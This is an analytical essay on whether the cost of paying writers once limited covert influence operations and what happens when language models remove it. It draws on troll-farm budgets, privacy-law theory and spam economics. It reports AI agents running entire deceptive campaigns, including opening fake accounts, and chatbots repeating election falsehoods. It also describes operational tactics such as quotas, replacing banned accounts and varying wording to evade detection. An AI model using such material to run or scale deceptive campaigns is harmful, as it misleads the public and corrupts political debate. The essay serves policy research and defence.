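# Labor Cost as an Unplanned Limit on Influence Operations, and What Could Replace It

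## How labor cost could limit influence operations

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes, says or does. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens, and so do political parties, companies and firms that sell the service. Since 2016, Meta and Twitter have removed well over a hundred influence operations from dozens of countries. Much of the work is writing posts, comments and invented news articles, and until recently people had to write nearly all of this text. Anyone who wanted to imitate a large group of people therefore had to pay at least a small group to write.

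The cost of paying people to write fake opinions may have done some good by limiting how many an influence operation could produce, although nobody designed it for that purpose. Large language models, the AI systems that write fluent text on request, can produce a short post for a fraction of a cent, so that limit may have disappeared. A deliberate limit, such as a fee, a computing puzzle or a cap on accounts, could perhaps replace it. Both ideas are plausible, but both depend on how influence operations spend their money.

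### The terms

The definition above is slightly broader than the one in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). It applies whether the message is true or false, and whoever is behind it. A case from the last American election campaign fits it well. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools later repeated its false claims.

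Propaganda is the broader category. It includes any deliberate attempt to shape perceptions and direct behavior in the propagandist's interest, whether openly or covertly. A state funeral is open propaganda because its sponsor is known. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude model to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

Astroturfing means faking grassroots support by making a few paid or automated voices look like many independent people. In 2020, for example, Facebook suspended a set of invented personas that had been spreading polarizing content about Brazilian politics, and linked them to Brazilian lawmakers, President Jair Bolsonaro and two of his sons. Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, most of it commercial. A spammer needs no disguise and can send the same advertisement to a million addresses. An astroturfer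 needs different text for each voice, because a hundred identical letters from a hundred supposed citizens would look fake. The astroturfer's writing costs therefore rise with each new voice, while the spammer pays for writing only once.

### What an operation pays for

A client who wanted the residents of a coastal town to appear hostile to a new port would need people to write posts that sound local. Investigators have caught foreign operators through a misused idiom, a recurring grammatical error, and even a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. The client would also need people to register or buy inauthentic accounts, meaning accounts that misrepresent who runs them, and give them names, photographs and a believable past.

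Operators then have to get their posts seen, so they join local groups, reply to popular accounts, set up sham news sites or hire click farms, whose workers supply likes and views by hand. Platforms look for networks of fake accounts, often by searching for copied text, so operators have to vary the wording and replace the accounts they lose. Somebody also has to choose the message, recruit workers, check their work, test messages on one platform before taking them to others, and report to the client.

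All of these steps require human work, not just writing. The labor share here means the fraction of an operation's total cost that pays for human work of any kind. A language model that only drafts posts removes part of this labor cost. For this reason, Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, analyzes only drafting, and warns that for some operations the accounts or the channels may cost more than the content.

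Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more message. For a manual campaign, Musser writes it as w/L, the hourly wage divided by the number of messages a worker produces in an hour, so a worker who earns $4 an hour and writes ten comments in that time costs 40 cents a comment. Because operators may copy and paste, making later messages cheaper than early ones, Musser treats w/L as an average over everything a worker posts in a shift, copies included. Fixed costs, such as the office, the software and the weeks spent learning a new tool, stay the same whether the operation sends a thousand messages or a million.

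### Deriving the labor cap

The labor cap is the limit on message volume that comes from having to pay people to produce messages. Take an operator with a budget B. Each message costs l in labor and k in everything else (its share of an account, of hosting, of paid promotion). The number of messages the operator can afford is

V = B / (l + k).

If labor becomes free, the volume rises to B / k. Dividing the new volume by the old gives (l + k) / k. Since the labor share s equals l / (l + k), that ratio is the same as

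1 / (1 − s).

An operator with a budget of $100,000 and a total cost of 50 cents a message can initially send 200,000 messages. The outcome then depends entirely on how the 50 cents is split between labor and other costs.

| Labor share | Labor per message | Other cost per message | Messages if labor is free | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 cents | 25 cents | 400,000 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 45 cents | 5 cents | 2,000,000 | 10 times |
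| 0.99 | 49.5 cents | half a cent | 20,000,000 | 100 times |

The largest gains from eliminating labor costs come when s, labor's share of spending, is close to 1. An operation that spends half its budget on people can at most double its output, but raising s from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the maximum output tenfold. In this range, even a modest error in estimating s makes a forecast too inaccurate to be useful.

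Labor costs rarely fall to zero. If a fraction r of the labor cost remains because a person still reads each draft before it goes out, volume grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − s + sr), where s is labor's original share of total cost. With s at 0.9 and r at 0.3, volume grows by a factor of 2.7 instead of 10.

Fixed costs, on the other hand, can make free labor seem to matter less than it does. If the operator spends $40,000 of the $100,000 on rent and software, and each message costs 27 cents in labor and 3 cents in other expenses, the operator again sends 200,000 messages. Labor is 54 percent of the whole budget, which would suggest that free labor would slightly more than double the volume. But the volume would rise to two million, because the rent does not grow with the number of messages. The formula should therefore use labor's share of the marginal cost, although published budgets usually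 give its share of the total.

The formula assumes a fixed budget and a constant k, so that the millionth account costs no more than the first. It also assumes that only money limits the operator, and this assumption matters most. An operation can grow only if its binding constraint, the limit currently holding it back, is relaxed. Suppose an operator has 200 accounts, each able to post about 20 times a day before the platform notices. Together they can publish about 4,000 messages a day. If the budget would already pay for 10,000, cheaper writing adds no messages, whatever the labor share. The operator might spend the savings on more accounts, but then volume depends on the price and survival of accounts.

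### Costs that protect by accident

Privacy law scholars have studied this kind of unplanned protection the longest. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) draws heavily on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's view that law is only one of the things that restrain people. Markets restrain them through prices, social norms through disapproval, and the physical and technical state of the world by making some acts difficult. Surden calls this last kind of restraint a structural constraint. A fence is an explicit structural constraint because somebody built it to keep people out. A latent one is a by-product of existing physical or technical conditions.

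Court records are Surden's best example. American case files often contain social security numbers and financial details, and they were public long before the internet. But anyone who wanted to exploit them had to visit the records office, request the files from a clerk and read through thousands of pages. No law prohibited collecting this information in bulk, and none was needed while the labor of searching deterred it. Courts then reduced that labor by putting searchable documents on public websites.

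Surden draws two lessons from such cases. First, legislators tend not to notice a latent constraint while it holds, since nothing goes wrong, so the absence of a law does not show that anyone decided to leave the interest unprotected. Second, the protection can disappear abruptly, because it ends when somebody invents a cheaper way to do what the constraint limited, without the legislative repeal that ending a statute would require.

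*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates one such loss in dollars. It starts from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that case that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." The paper estimates that following a car covertly takes five vehicles with an agent in each. At $50 an hour per agent and $25 an hour to run all five vehicles, this costs $275 an hour, or $184,800 over the 28 days. GPS tracking for the same period costs $240, or 36 cents an hour, which covers two agents for an hour to install the device, two agents for an hour to remove it, and a $40 monthly fee.

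The radio beeper, an older device that one car with two agents could follow, lowered the cost only to about $105 an hour because people still had to drive. Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a tenfold fall in cost as the sign that an old protection has gone. GPS would meet that threshold, but the beeper would not. They concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They leave out the cost of equipment and of analyzing what the police collect, so their figures cover little beyond the marginal cost of gathering locations.

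Their numbers show a weakness in the labor-cap formula. Agents account for $250 of the $275 cost, or 91 percent, so the formula would predict an elevenfold fall if labor became free. The cost actually fell 770-fold, because GPS eliminated the cars as well as most of the agents' hours. Something similar could happen with propaganda if AI took over more than the writing. In September 2026, the *New York Times* article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that AI agents had handled every stage of some campaigns, including opening the accounts.

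Surden thought lawmakers could replace a lost constraint with a law or another device, and cited copyright as a precedent. Once photocopiers and the internet had made copying cheap, publishers added technical locks to make it hard again. In *Desirable Inefficiency*, Ohm and Frankle developed the idea into a method. They collected digital systems that designers had deliberately made slower or less efficient. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fiber-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds and reduces the advantage of the fastest traders. Phones make their owners wait after a mistyped passcode. Some anti-spam proposals would attach proof of work to each email, a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but little to check. In each case a simpler and faster system would do the basic job, but the added inefficiency serves another purpose, such as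 fairness, that a machine cannot easily measure.

Ohm and Frankle favor such burdens because a designer can adjust them. They imagine a rule that delays every face-recognition result by four minutes. The delay would defeat a stalker who photographs a stranger in the street but would hardly bother someone sorting holiday pictures, because the stalker needs the answer more urgently. A charge on messages would need a similar difference between users, and the obvious candidate is volume, since an astroturfer must send thousands of messages and a citizen sends a few.

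Surden notes that structural constraints are over-inclusive, meaning that they block harmless and even valuable conduct along with the bad. The cost of labor limited troll farms, but it also limited neighborhood associations that had a fair complaint and no money for leaflets. A cost is not necessarily worth having just because it limited something. Surden asks lawmakers to identify the particular conduct they object to and to aim the replacement constraint at it, instead of burdening everybody as the old cost did.

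### Cap or deterrent

A cap limits how much an operator does, while a deterrent stops the attempt. Surden draws a similar distinction between a car whose computer prevents it from exceeding 100 miles an hour and a speed limit backed by fines. Drivers will still break the speed limit if they value speed more than the expected fine, which is the chance of detection times the chance of conviction times the penalty.

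The labor cost of propaganda doesn't fit neatly into either kind. Surden describes structural constraints as more or less binary, blocking conduct until they are removed. Having to pay writers never blocked anyone that way. Russia's Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg organization that posed as American activists online, operated despite having to pay its staff. Court records are a better comparison, since a determined lawyer could always search one file and the labor only prevented searching all of them.

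Labor cost can also deter operators who weigh each message against its return. For example, a swindler who earns an average of one cent per personal letter would lose money if each letter cost 40 cents to write, however large the budget. At a tenth of a cent per letter, the scheme would be profitable, and the swindler would go from sending nothing to sending as many letters as possible. A government trying to unsettle a neighbor has no comparable revenue per message, so its budget limits its spending. Cheaper writing may therefore enlarge existing operations or bring in people who never tried before, and Goldstein and colleagues expect both.

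### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case for replacing the lost cost needs six claims to hold.

1. Labor was a large share of what an operation cost. Half is not large enough to matter much; the formula yields a tenfold change only from nine tenths upward.
2. Labor was the binding constraint. An operator can spend nine tenths of its money on writers and still have stopped where its accounts ran out.
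3. AI removes the cost. If people must still read, correct and approve what a model drafts, it removes only some.
4. No remaining cost takes its place. Accounts, reach and the avoidance of detection were always part of the bill, and any of them could become the new ceiling.
5. More volume does more harm. DiResta accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns and regards their effect on public opinion as unsettled. The aim may not be persuasion in any case. Russian operations now seldom try to change beliefs and try to change what people talk about, according to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, who introduce new research on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads fabricated stories about Ukraine's president.
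6. A deliberate friction can restore the limit at a price ordinary users accept. Friction here means any cost in money, time, effort or computation that an action carries, whether or not anyone intended it. The price is bearable only if there is headroom, the ratio between the volume at which abuse stops paying and the volume an ordinary user needs.

The first four claims together support a forecast that fake messages will multiply, and the fifth gives a reason to care. The sixth is somewhat separate. If labor never limited anyone, a fee or a puzzle might still reduce abuse, but it would be a new barrier rather than the return of an old one. The first five could also all be true and the sixth false, in which case the old limit is permanently lost.

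### Two imagined operators

Labor cost does not limit every influence operation. Suppose a ministry has $1 million a month and wants to place 50,000 comments in a neighboring country's newspapers and forums. At 50 cents each, the comments cost $25,000. Free writing would save the ministry most of that money, but it would post no more comments, so strictly speaking, the labor cap never applied to it.

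The ministry may still lack people. Suppose it can find only twelve loyal employees who write the neighbor's language convincingly, and no wage it can offer will get it a thirteenth this year. The shortage of writers then limits the volume, and a language model that writes the language well would lift that limit immediately. This is not a labor cap by the definition, and the formula doesn't cover it, because the ministry still has money to spend. For a rich state, the relevant saving from AI could be in scarce skill, which evidence about wages would not show.

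The second operator is a small public relations firm that charges $20,000 to run a campaign and keeps $5,000 as profit. The remaining $15,000 buys 30,000 messages at 50 cents each. Writers receive 40 of those 50 cents, so labor cost directly limits how many messages the firm can produce. With a labor share of 0.8, the formula predicts that output would rise fivefold, to 150,000 messages, if writing cost nothing.

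The firm has a contract for a campaign, however, and may have no reason to send five times as many messages. It could deliver the same 30,000 messages for $3,000 and keep the other $12,000. Volume would rise if the client counts messages, or if a rival firm offers 150,000 for the same fee, and Goldstein and colleagues expect firms that automate their writing to gain a competitive advantage. Otherwise, the public would see the same number of messages from the campaign even though labor no longer limits it, but the firm would have time to take on more clients because each campaign would take much less work.

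## What troll farms paid for human work

The first two premises are that labor made up most of an operation's cost and that it was the binding constraint. Testing them requires financial records, which covert operators do not publish, but hackers, undercover reporters and American prosecutors have exposed much of the finances of one operator, the Internet Research Agency. It was a troll farm, an office whose staff post under invented identities. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who held Russian state catering contracts, paid for it through his company Concord as part of a larger effort called Project Lakhta internally.

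### The Agency's budgets

In 2014 hackers leaked emails and planning documents from the Agency. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia’s Troll Army Hit America* reported that the Agency employed more than 600 people and would spend more than $10 million that year if it kept spending at its December-to-April rate. Managers had earmarked half of the budget to be paid in cash.

Most of the staff wrote in Russian for Russian readers, according to *The Russians Who Exposed Russia’s Trolls*, a history by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab. An English-language project began in April 2014 with 25 employees and a first-month budget of just over $75,000, or about $3,000 per employee, including expenses. The daily quota was 50 comments under news articles and 50 tweets from ten accounts. Each employee also ran six Facebook accounts that had to publish at least three posts a day.

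The pay was good by local standards. A former employee told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that she earned 40,000 rubles a month when most journalists made 25,000 to 30,000. By 2017 the lowest rank in the American department earned 60,000 rubles, about $1,050, and managers earned twice that, according to a former employee who spoke to the Russian news outlet RBC, cited in The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Troll Factory's Methods and Figures Revealed* (2017).

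Firmer totals came out in 2018, when American prosecutors charged Elena Khusyaynova, Project Lakhta's chief accountant, with conspiracy. In *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova*, the FBI agent David Holt (2018) took the totals from her own budgets and converted them at 60 rubles to the dollar.

| Period | Rubles | Dollars | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2016 | 720 million | 12 million | Actual spending |
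| All of 2017 | 733 million | 12.2 million | Actual spending |
| February 2017 | 60 million | 1 million | Monthly budget |
| February 2018 | 100 million | 1.7 million | Monthly budget |
| June 2018 | 114 million | 1.9 million | Monthly budget |

These sums paid for work aimed at Russia itself, Ukraine, the European Union and the United States. Holt states that only some of the work targeted Americans, so $12 million overstates the spending on interference in an American election. RBC put the American department's spending at about $2.3 million for the 2016 election cycle, according to Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked “Troll Factory”* (2017).

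### What one post cost

To calculate a price per message from budgets, Musser needed an hourly wage and an hourly output, but found only scattered reports of either. The lowest wage came from Cyber Front Z, a later Russian troll farm that offered an undercover reporter a job in 2022 for the equivalent of $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. The highest came from Internet Research Agency advertisements in 2014 and 2015 offering 40,000 rubles a month, which Musser converts to between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. This last range is wide because the ruble collapsed in late 2014 and because nobody knows whether staff worked 160 or 240 hours a month.

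Output also varied. Cyber Front Z wanted 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the Internet Research Agency's 50 tweets a day come to between 5 and 6.25 an hour. Musser therefore let the wage w range from $1.41 to $9.53 and the output L from 5 to 25 posts an hour, and sampled at random from each range with every value equally likely. The cost per post can range from 6 cents ($1.41 / 25) to $1.91 ($9.53 / 5).

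The mean cost per post is 44 cents, which is the average wage of $5.47 an hour multiplied by the average time per post of 0.0805 hours. That time is the mean of 1/L, or ln(25/5) / 20. Dividing the average wage by the average speed of 15 posts an hour would give only 36 cents, because slow writers raise the mean cost by more than fast writers lower it.

Few real posts probably cost 44 cents, because the random draws pair one organization's wages with the other's quotas. When each organization's wages are matched with its own quotas, a Cyber Front Z comment cost roughly 7 to 11 cents and an Internet Research Agency tweet roughly 57 cents to $1.52. The tweet range divides wages by tweets alone. If the same employee also had to write the 50 article comments and the Facebook posts, the cost per message falls by more than half. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten, which is enough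 for a comparison with a machine that writes a message for a fraction of a cent.

The American department, by contrast, published just over 1,000 pieces of content a week in September 2016, about a dozen for each of its 80 to 90 employees. Its payroll was about $1 million a year, so each piece cost about $19 in salary, more than forty times Musser's mean. The employees also designed images, built up pages with large followings, and recruited real Americans to hold rallies. RBC estimated that their posts reached between 20 and 30 million people that month. The low output and the range of other work suggest that the number of messages was not the department's main concern.

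### How large the labor share was

If the cash half of the Agency's 2014 budget paid for labor and the other half paid for everything else, free labor would only have doubled its output. Forecasts of AI propaganda usually describe a much larger increase.

The writers' pay was at most half of the budget. The 600 staff also included managers, designers, analysts and computer technicians, and Musser suspects that the writers earned less than these colleagues. Some of the cash may also have been spent on things other than work. If writers received 60 percent of the cash, their pay was 30 percent of the budget, and a machine that replaced only them would have raised output by about 43 percent.

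The bound assumes that the Agency paid all its wages in cash. Five million dollars divided among 600 people comes to about $700 a month each, but the advertised 40,000 rubles were worth more than $1,100 in mid-2014. Either many employees earned much less than advertised, or some salaries came out of the other half of the budget.

Labor's share of the marginal cost could have been higher. If $4 million of the remaining $5 million went to rent, servers and other costs that do not grow with the number of messages, labor would be five sixths of the marginal cost, and free labor would multiply output by six. That is a generous assumption, since more writers need more office space.

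RBC's figures for the American department support the same conclusion. The department spent about $120,000 on advertising and $80,000 on American activists over two years. If the $2.3 million covers those same two years, about $2 million of it, or 87 percent, went to salaries, and the formula gives almost eightfold growth. But that leaves only $100,000 for rent, servers and equipment, so the Agency probably paid for some of these centrally.

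Paid promotion on American platforms was a minor expense. Between January and June 2018, Khusyaynova's budgets included just over $60,000 for Facebook advertisements, $6,000 for Instagram and $18,000 for bloggers and Twitter accounts, less than 1 percent of the more than $10 million that Project Lakhta planned to spend in those months. The rest covered salaries, office rent, proxy servers (relays that hide where a user is connecting from), paid posts, Russian advertising and several news sites, but Holt does not say how it was divided. Labor was probably the largest expense, so most of premise 1 probably holds, but only the American department's figures put labor near the nine tenths of spending at which cheap writing would transform an operation.

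### Whether money was what ran out

Premise 2 holds only if the Agency had a large wage bill, a fixed budget, and fewer messages than it wanted.

Some evidence suggests that cash was tight. In November 2017 Khusyaynova told Concord that she was urgently waiting for a payment, and in April 2018 she was waiting for the rest of March's money. But the planned monthly budget nearly doubled between February 2017 and June 2018, so the sponsor could find more when it wanted to. The German Marshall Fund's *Target USA* pointed out that $12.2 million is small compared with government budgets. The sponsor may therefore have been closer to the imagined ministry than to the public relations firm, although a lower price might still have led it to order more.

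In 2013 Aleksey Soskovets, who interviewed applicants for the Agency, gave a different reason for hiring people. He told an undercover reporter that the job was to raise the number of visits to a site. Robots could do that, he said, but search engines such as Yandex sometimes banned them, and "that's why it was decided to do it with people." By this account, cheap automation already existed, but the Agency paid people because automated visits risked being detected.

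Skill was scarce as well. Although the Agency hired English teachers, BuzzFeed found most of the leaked English comments barely coherent. The commenters reported that readers of conservative American sites were hostile to pro-Russian remarks and assumed somebody had paid for them. More comments of that quality would have achieved little. At the Russian-language desks, the problem was motivation. A man who applied for a job in 2013 told a reporter that nobody upstairs read the posts, so he copied text from Wikipedia.

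The Agency also lost accounts. When Facebook blocked one, the IT department bought new proxy servers and issued new internet addresses so that the employee could start again. Money, language, effort and accounts each limited some of the Agency's work. Cheap, fluent and varied writing would have eased several of these limits at once.

### Eight commentators and 33.9 million comments

Simple bots, programs that post automatically, may have let influence operations grow past the limit set by labor costs before language models worked well. The evidence for this comes mainly from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm that works for the Russian presidential administration. The firm is best known for Doppelgänger, a campaign that publishes fabricated articles on copies of real news sites.

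In 2024 journalists obtained thousands of files from the firm's servers. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes an internal report that credited the firm's bots, the "Russian Digital Army," with 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year. The personnel records list "ideologists," eight "commentators" and a bot-farm operator.

Divided evenly, the total is about 1.06 million comments a month for each commentator. A Cyber Front Z employee who wrote 200 comments in each of 22 shifts would produce 4,400. The commentators would have had to work 240 times as fast, writing 100 comments a minute for eight hours a day. At 44 cents each, the 33.9 million comments would have cost $14.9 million, more than Project Lakhta spent in all of 2017. If the total is anywhere near true, people did not write these comments, and wages did not limit their number.

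The same files contain quotas that people could have met. A project for Germany and France called for 400 article comments, 180 memes and 60 cartoons. Another, aimed at Ukrainians, called for 300 comments a day. A plan to cover 20 regions of Ukraine set a target of 50,000 comments a month, which eleven or twelve employees working at Cyber Front Z's pace could have written. An operator whose bots produce 8 million comments a month has no obvious reason to ask for 400, so the firm most likely valued this work differently from the bots' output.

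Language models were also widely available by 2024, and instructions in the files such as "Write a 400-character comment from a 38-year-old American woman" would suit a model as well as an employee. Some of the 33.9 million may therefore be AI text. Counts from before ChatGPT existed are better evidence about simple bots. According to The New Times' *In 2024, bots left 42 million comments on "VKontakte"* (2025), Botnadzor, a project that tracks fake accounts on the Russian social network VKontakte, counted about 10 million comments in 2020, 16.5 million in 2021 and more than 42 million in 2024. People may have typed some of these comments, but the volumes are well beyond what the Internet Research Agency's quotas would suggest for a few hundred staff.

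One objection is that comments like these were worth little, because they were repetitive, platforms could detect them, and the seller counted them itself. Cardiff University's *Putin’s ‘Little Grey Men’* (2024) describes Doppelgänger's accounts as disposable and created in batches. An operator buys accounts this way when it expects to lose them. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) examined a separate network of Telegram comment bots, which pushed "essentially the same menu of talking points" to channels in Russia and in occupied Ukraine, with 69 themes in all. Repeated themes are weaker evidence than repeated wording, since a government's real supporters also repeat its themes.

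The firm's numbers are suspect because it used them to impress the officials who paid it. Its claimed rate would amount to about 100 million comments a year, more than twice what Botnadzor found on VKontakte in 2024, though the comparison is rough because the firm worked on several platforms. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* (2026) covers a second leak, in which an internal report estimated that one fake video could have reached 86 million views. RFE/RL could not verify the number. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) draws on more than 3,000 of the firm's documents and concludes that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact.

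The firm's comments cost it almost nothing, yet the wider effort still employs hundreds of people, including graduates of Russia's leading school for diplomats, to fabricate news stories in several languages. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”*, judges from hacked correspondence that even this team has had more failures than successes. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reviews the firm's plans for 2026, which turn toward reference sites and fake think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The think-tank project's target is 50 publications a month on each of four sites, according to a translation by Khodorkovsky in *Projects 2026*.

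An operator with 8 million comments a month was thus planning for 200 articles. Bots had already lifted the limit on the number of comments, so any labor cap that remained in 2024 applied to text that could pass as the work of separate, literate people. Language models produce such text cheaply, so the bots' failure is weak evidence of how their successors will do.

### Officials who write as part of the job

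China's government has almost entirely avoided paying wages for propaganda comments. For years, though, journalists and scholars believed that it paid ordinary citizens 50 Chinese cents, about 8 American cents, for each comment praising it, and people called the writers the "50-cent party." Musser noted that the rumored fee was close to the 44-cent estimate, but that comparison mistakenly treats the fee as about 50 American cents.

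The rumor of a fee per post was wrong, according to King, Pan and Roberts (2017) in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. They studied emails that an anonymous blogger had released from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southern China. The emails date from 2013 and 2014 and contain 43,757 posts that writers had sent in to claim credit for finished assignments. More than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, contributed 99.3 percent of the posts. King and colleagues found no evidence of such a fee or of any other extra pay. They guess that posting was part of an existing government job or improved the writer's performance review. They also looked for signs of bots and concluded that identifiable people had written the posts.

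They extrapolate from Zhanggong to the rest of the country and estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. These would cost $197 million at Musser's 44 cents each, or about $36 million at the rumored 8 cents, but the additional cash cost seems to be close to zero. Fewer than 9,000 people working full time could write that many posts at 200 a shift. If the work were spread across two million people, the highest number that outsiders have suspected, each would write about four posts a week.

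A state that can give the task to people already on its payroll faces no practical labor cap. The work takes officials away from other duties, such as collecting taxes, but nobody has to approve a larger budget. In Zhanggong the posts came in bursts. Some 1,100 followed riots in the town of Shanshan, and more than 18,000 accompanied the tomb-sweeping festival, a traditional time for protest. About 80 percent were cheerleading, and almost none argued with critics. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people at moments when they might gather in the streets, so the volume probably depended on how much distraction the government wanted. Musser thinks full automation could already suit a campaign like this, since the quality of any single post hardly matters.

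Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Smoke and mirrors* (2023) reported on a similar operation inside Russia, where a state-funded body called Dialogue Regions recruits teachers to write pro-Kremlin posts. Dialogue Regions was due to receive 24 billion rubles in 2024, more than thirty times what Project Lakhta spent in 2017. Only part of that money would pay for posts, but the total suggests how much the Russian state can spend when it considers the work important.

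### Staff who talk

Employing people also protects the public by making an operation easier to expose, which the formula leaves out. Employees talk to friends and reporters, and some apply for the job in order to expose it. Their employer also has to keep records to pay and supervise them.

The Internet Research Agency registered as a company on July 26, 2013. Within weeks Natalya Lvova, who had answered one of its advertisements, described the office on VKontakte. Two journalists, Alexandra Garmazhapova and Andrei Soshnikov, then posed as applicants and published what they saw. The Agency photocopied applicants' passports but did not check who they were. In late 2014 the activist Lyudmila Savchuk worked there undercover for two months. She later told her story to newspapers, sued the Agency for employing her without a contract, and won one ruble in compensation.

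Suppose each employee has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing the operation, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reveals it in a given year is then 0.99 raised to the number of employees. That is about one in 400 for 600 people, 45 percent for 80 people (roughly the size of the American department), and 91 percent for the Social Design Agency's eight commentators and one bot operator. The 1 percent is invented, and real employees influence one another. Still, the chance of secrecy shrinks exponentially as staff are added, while the wage bill grows only in proportion.

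Paying and supervising people also creates records that can expose an operation. Concord disguised its payments as fees for software support and spread them over about fourteen bank accounts, but Khusyaynova prepared hundreds of vouchers and budgets, often with the names of all the front companies on the same page. Her monthly budgets, which itemized spending on Facebook advertisements, American activists and garbage disposal, became the core of the case against her. The Zhanggong writers sent emails to prove that they had done their assignments, and the Social Design Agency kept tallies to satisfy a client. Hackers rather than defectors released both sets of files, but an operation with no workers to supervise would have had fewer records to steal.

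Exposure alone does not stop an operation. Russian journalists had described the Internet Research Agency in detail by 2015, but its spending continued. Facebook did not announce that it had deleted 470 linked accounts until September 2017. That month one of the defendants wrote of "a slight crisis here at work: the FBI busted our activity," according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. Project Lakhta's budget for June 2018 was the largest in Holt's affidavit. Pamment and Tsurtsumia found that the Social Design Agency had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its position.

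Small, heavily automated teams leak too. John Mark Dougan, a former American policeman living in Russia, is a central figure in the Storm-1516 campaign and wrote his own software for mass-publishing AI-generated articles. In November 2026, hackers released data from his computers. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) describes several years of chats found in the data, including quarrels with his superiors. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that an associate regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Earlier press reports had placed this associate in a Russian military intelligence unit. Although software had taken over much of the publishing, Dougan still had to be paid, and the data confirmed that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, was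 financing him.

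## Spam: what happened when sending became almost free

Email spammers cut the cost of an extra message to almost nothing long before language models existed, so spam shows what limits volume once labor no longer does. For comparison, *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) used a rough estimate of at least $250,000 for posting a million advertising letters. A spammer for hire charged a little under $80 to send a million emails, less than a three-thousandth of that price. Spam volume grew enormously, to more than 120 billion messages a day by one estimate from the time, and nearly all of those messages earned nothing.

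### From the click to the card payment

An advertising email makes money only if somebody buys something. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, follows one email through every step of a sale. On October 27, 2010, the Grum botnet, a network of hijacked computers under criminals' remote control, sent an email advertising an official Viagra site. The link led to a web address that a Russian registrar had issued nine days earlier. The server that directed browsers from that address to the shop was in China, and the shop, "Pharmacy Express," ran on a machine in Brazil. A payment page in Turkey took the customer's card details, and the customer's bank sent the money to Azerigazbank, a bank in Baku. Ten days later the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

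Spammers rarely ran such shops themselves. Pharmacy Express belonged to an affiliate program, a business that designs the storefront, arranges payment and shipping, and pays outside advertisers a commission. Spammers typically earned 30 to 50 percent of each sale they brought in. A message was therefore worth sending if

q × m > c,

where q is the chance that the message leads to a sale, m is the spammer's earnings per sale and c is the cost of sending. When c is nearly zero, a minute q is enough, and the spammer does best by sending as much as possible.

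### Twenty-eight sales

Nobody outside the business knew q, because spammers do not publish their sales. Kanich and colleagues measured it by infiltrating Storm, one of the large botnets of the time. Storm's master servers issued orders, which proxy machines relayed to ordinary infected computers, called workers, that sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which Storm then used as proxies. As orders passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the links in the emails with links to a harmless copy of the pharmacy.

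The copy looked like the real shop up to the checkout button, which returned an error message before anyone could enter a card number. The researchers counted each click on that button as a sale, though some customers might have backed out or used a card that failed. They excluded security companies' automated visitors, which made 87 percent of the requests to the site. Their experiment added no spam, since the workers would otherwise have received the same orders through other proxies.

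| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, March 21 to April 15, 2008 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that workers had orders to send | 347,590,389 | |
| Emails that a mail server accepted | about 82.7 million | 23.8 percent |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The 28 purchases came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 for every million emails. At the retail price of $80 per million, sending the emails would have cost about ten times what customers spent. A spammer on a 50 percent commission would have kept only $3.93 per million, and so would have had to send at about a twentieth of the retail price to break even.

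Storm nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators were also the advertisers and so paid no retail price for sending. The pharmacy campaign and the campaigns that spread Storm itself used almost identical mixes of addresses, which suggests a single owner. In that case the main expense was a fixed labor cost, the wages of perhaps two or three good programmers who wrote and maintained the software.

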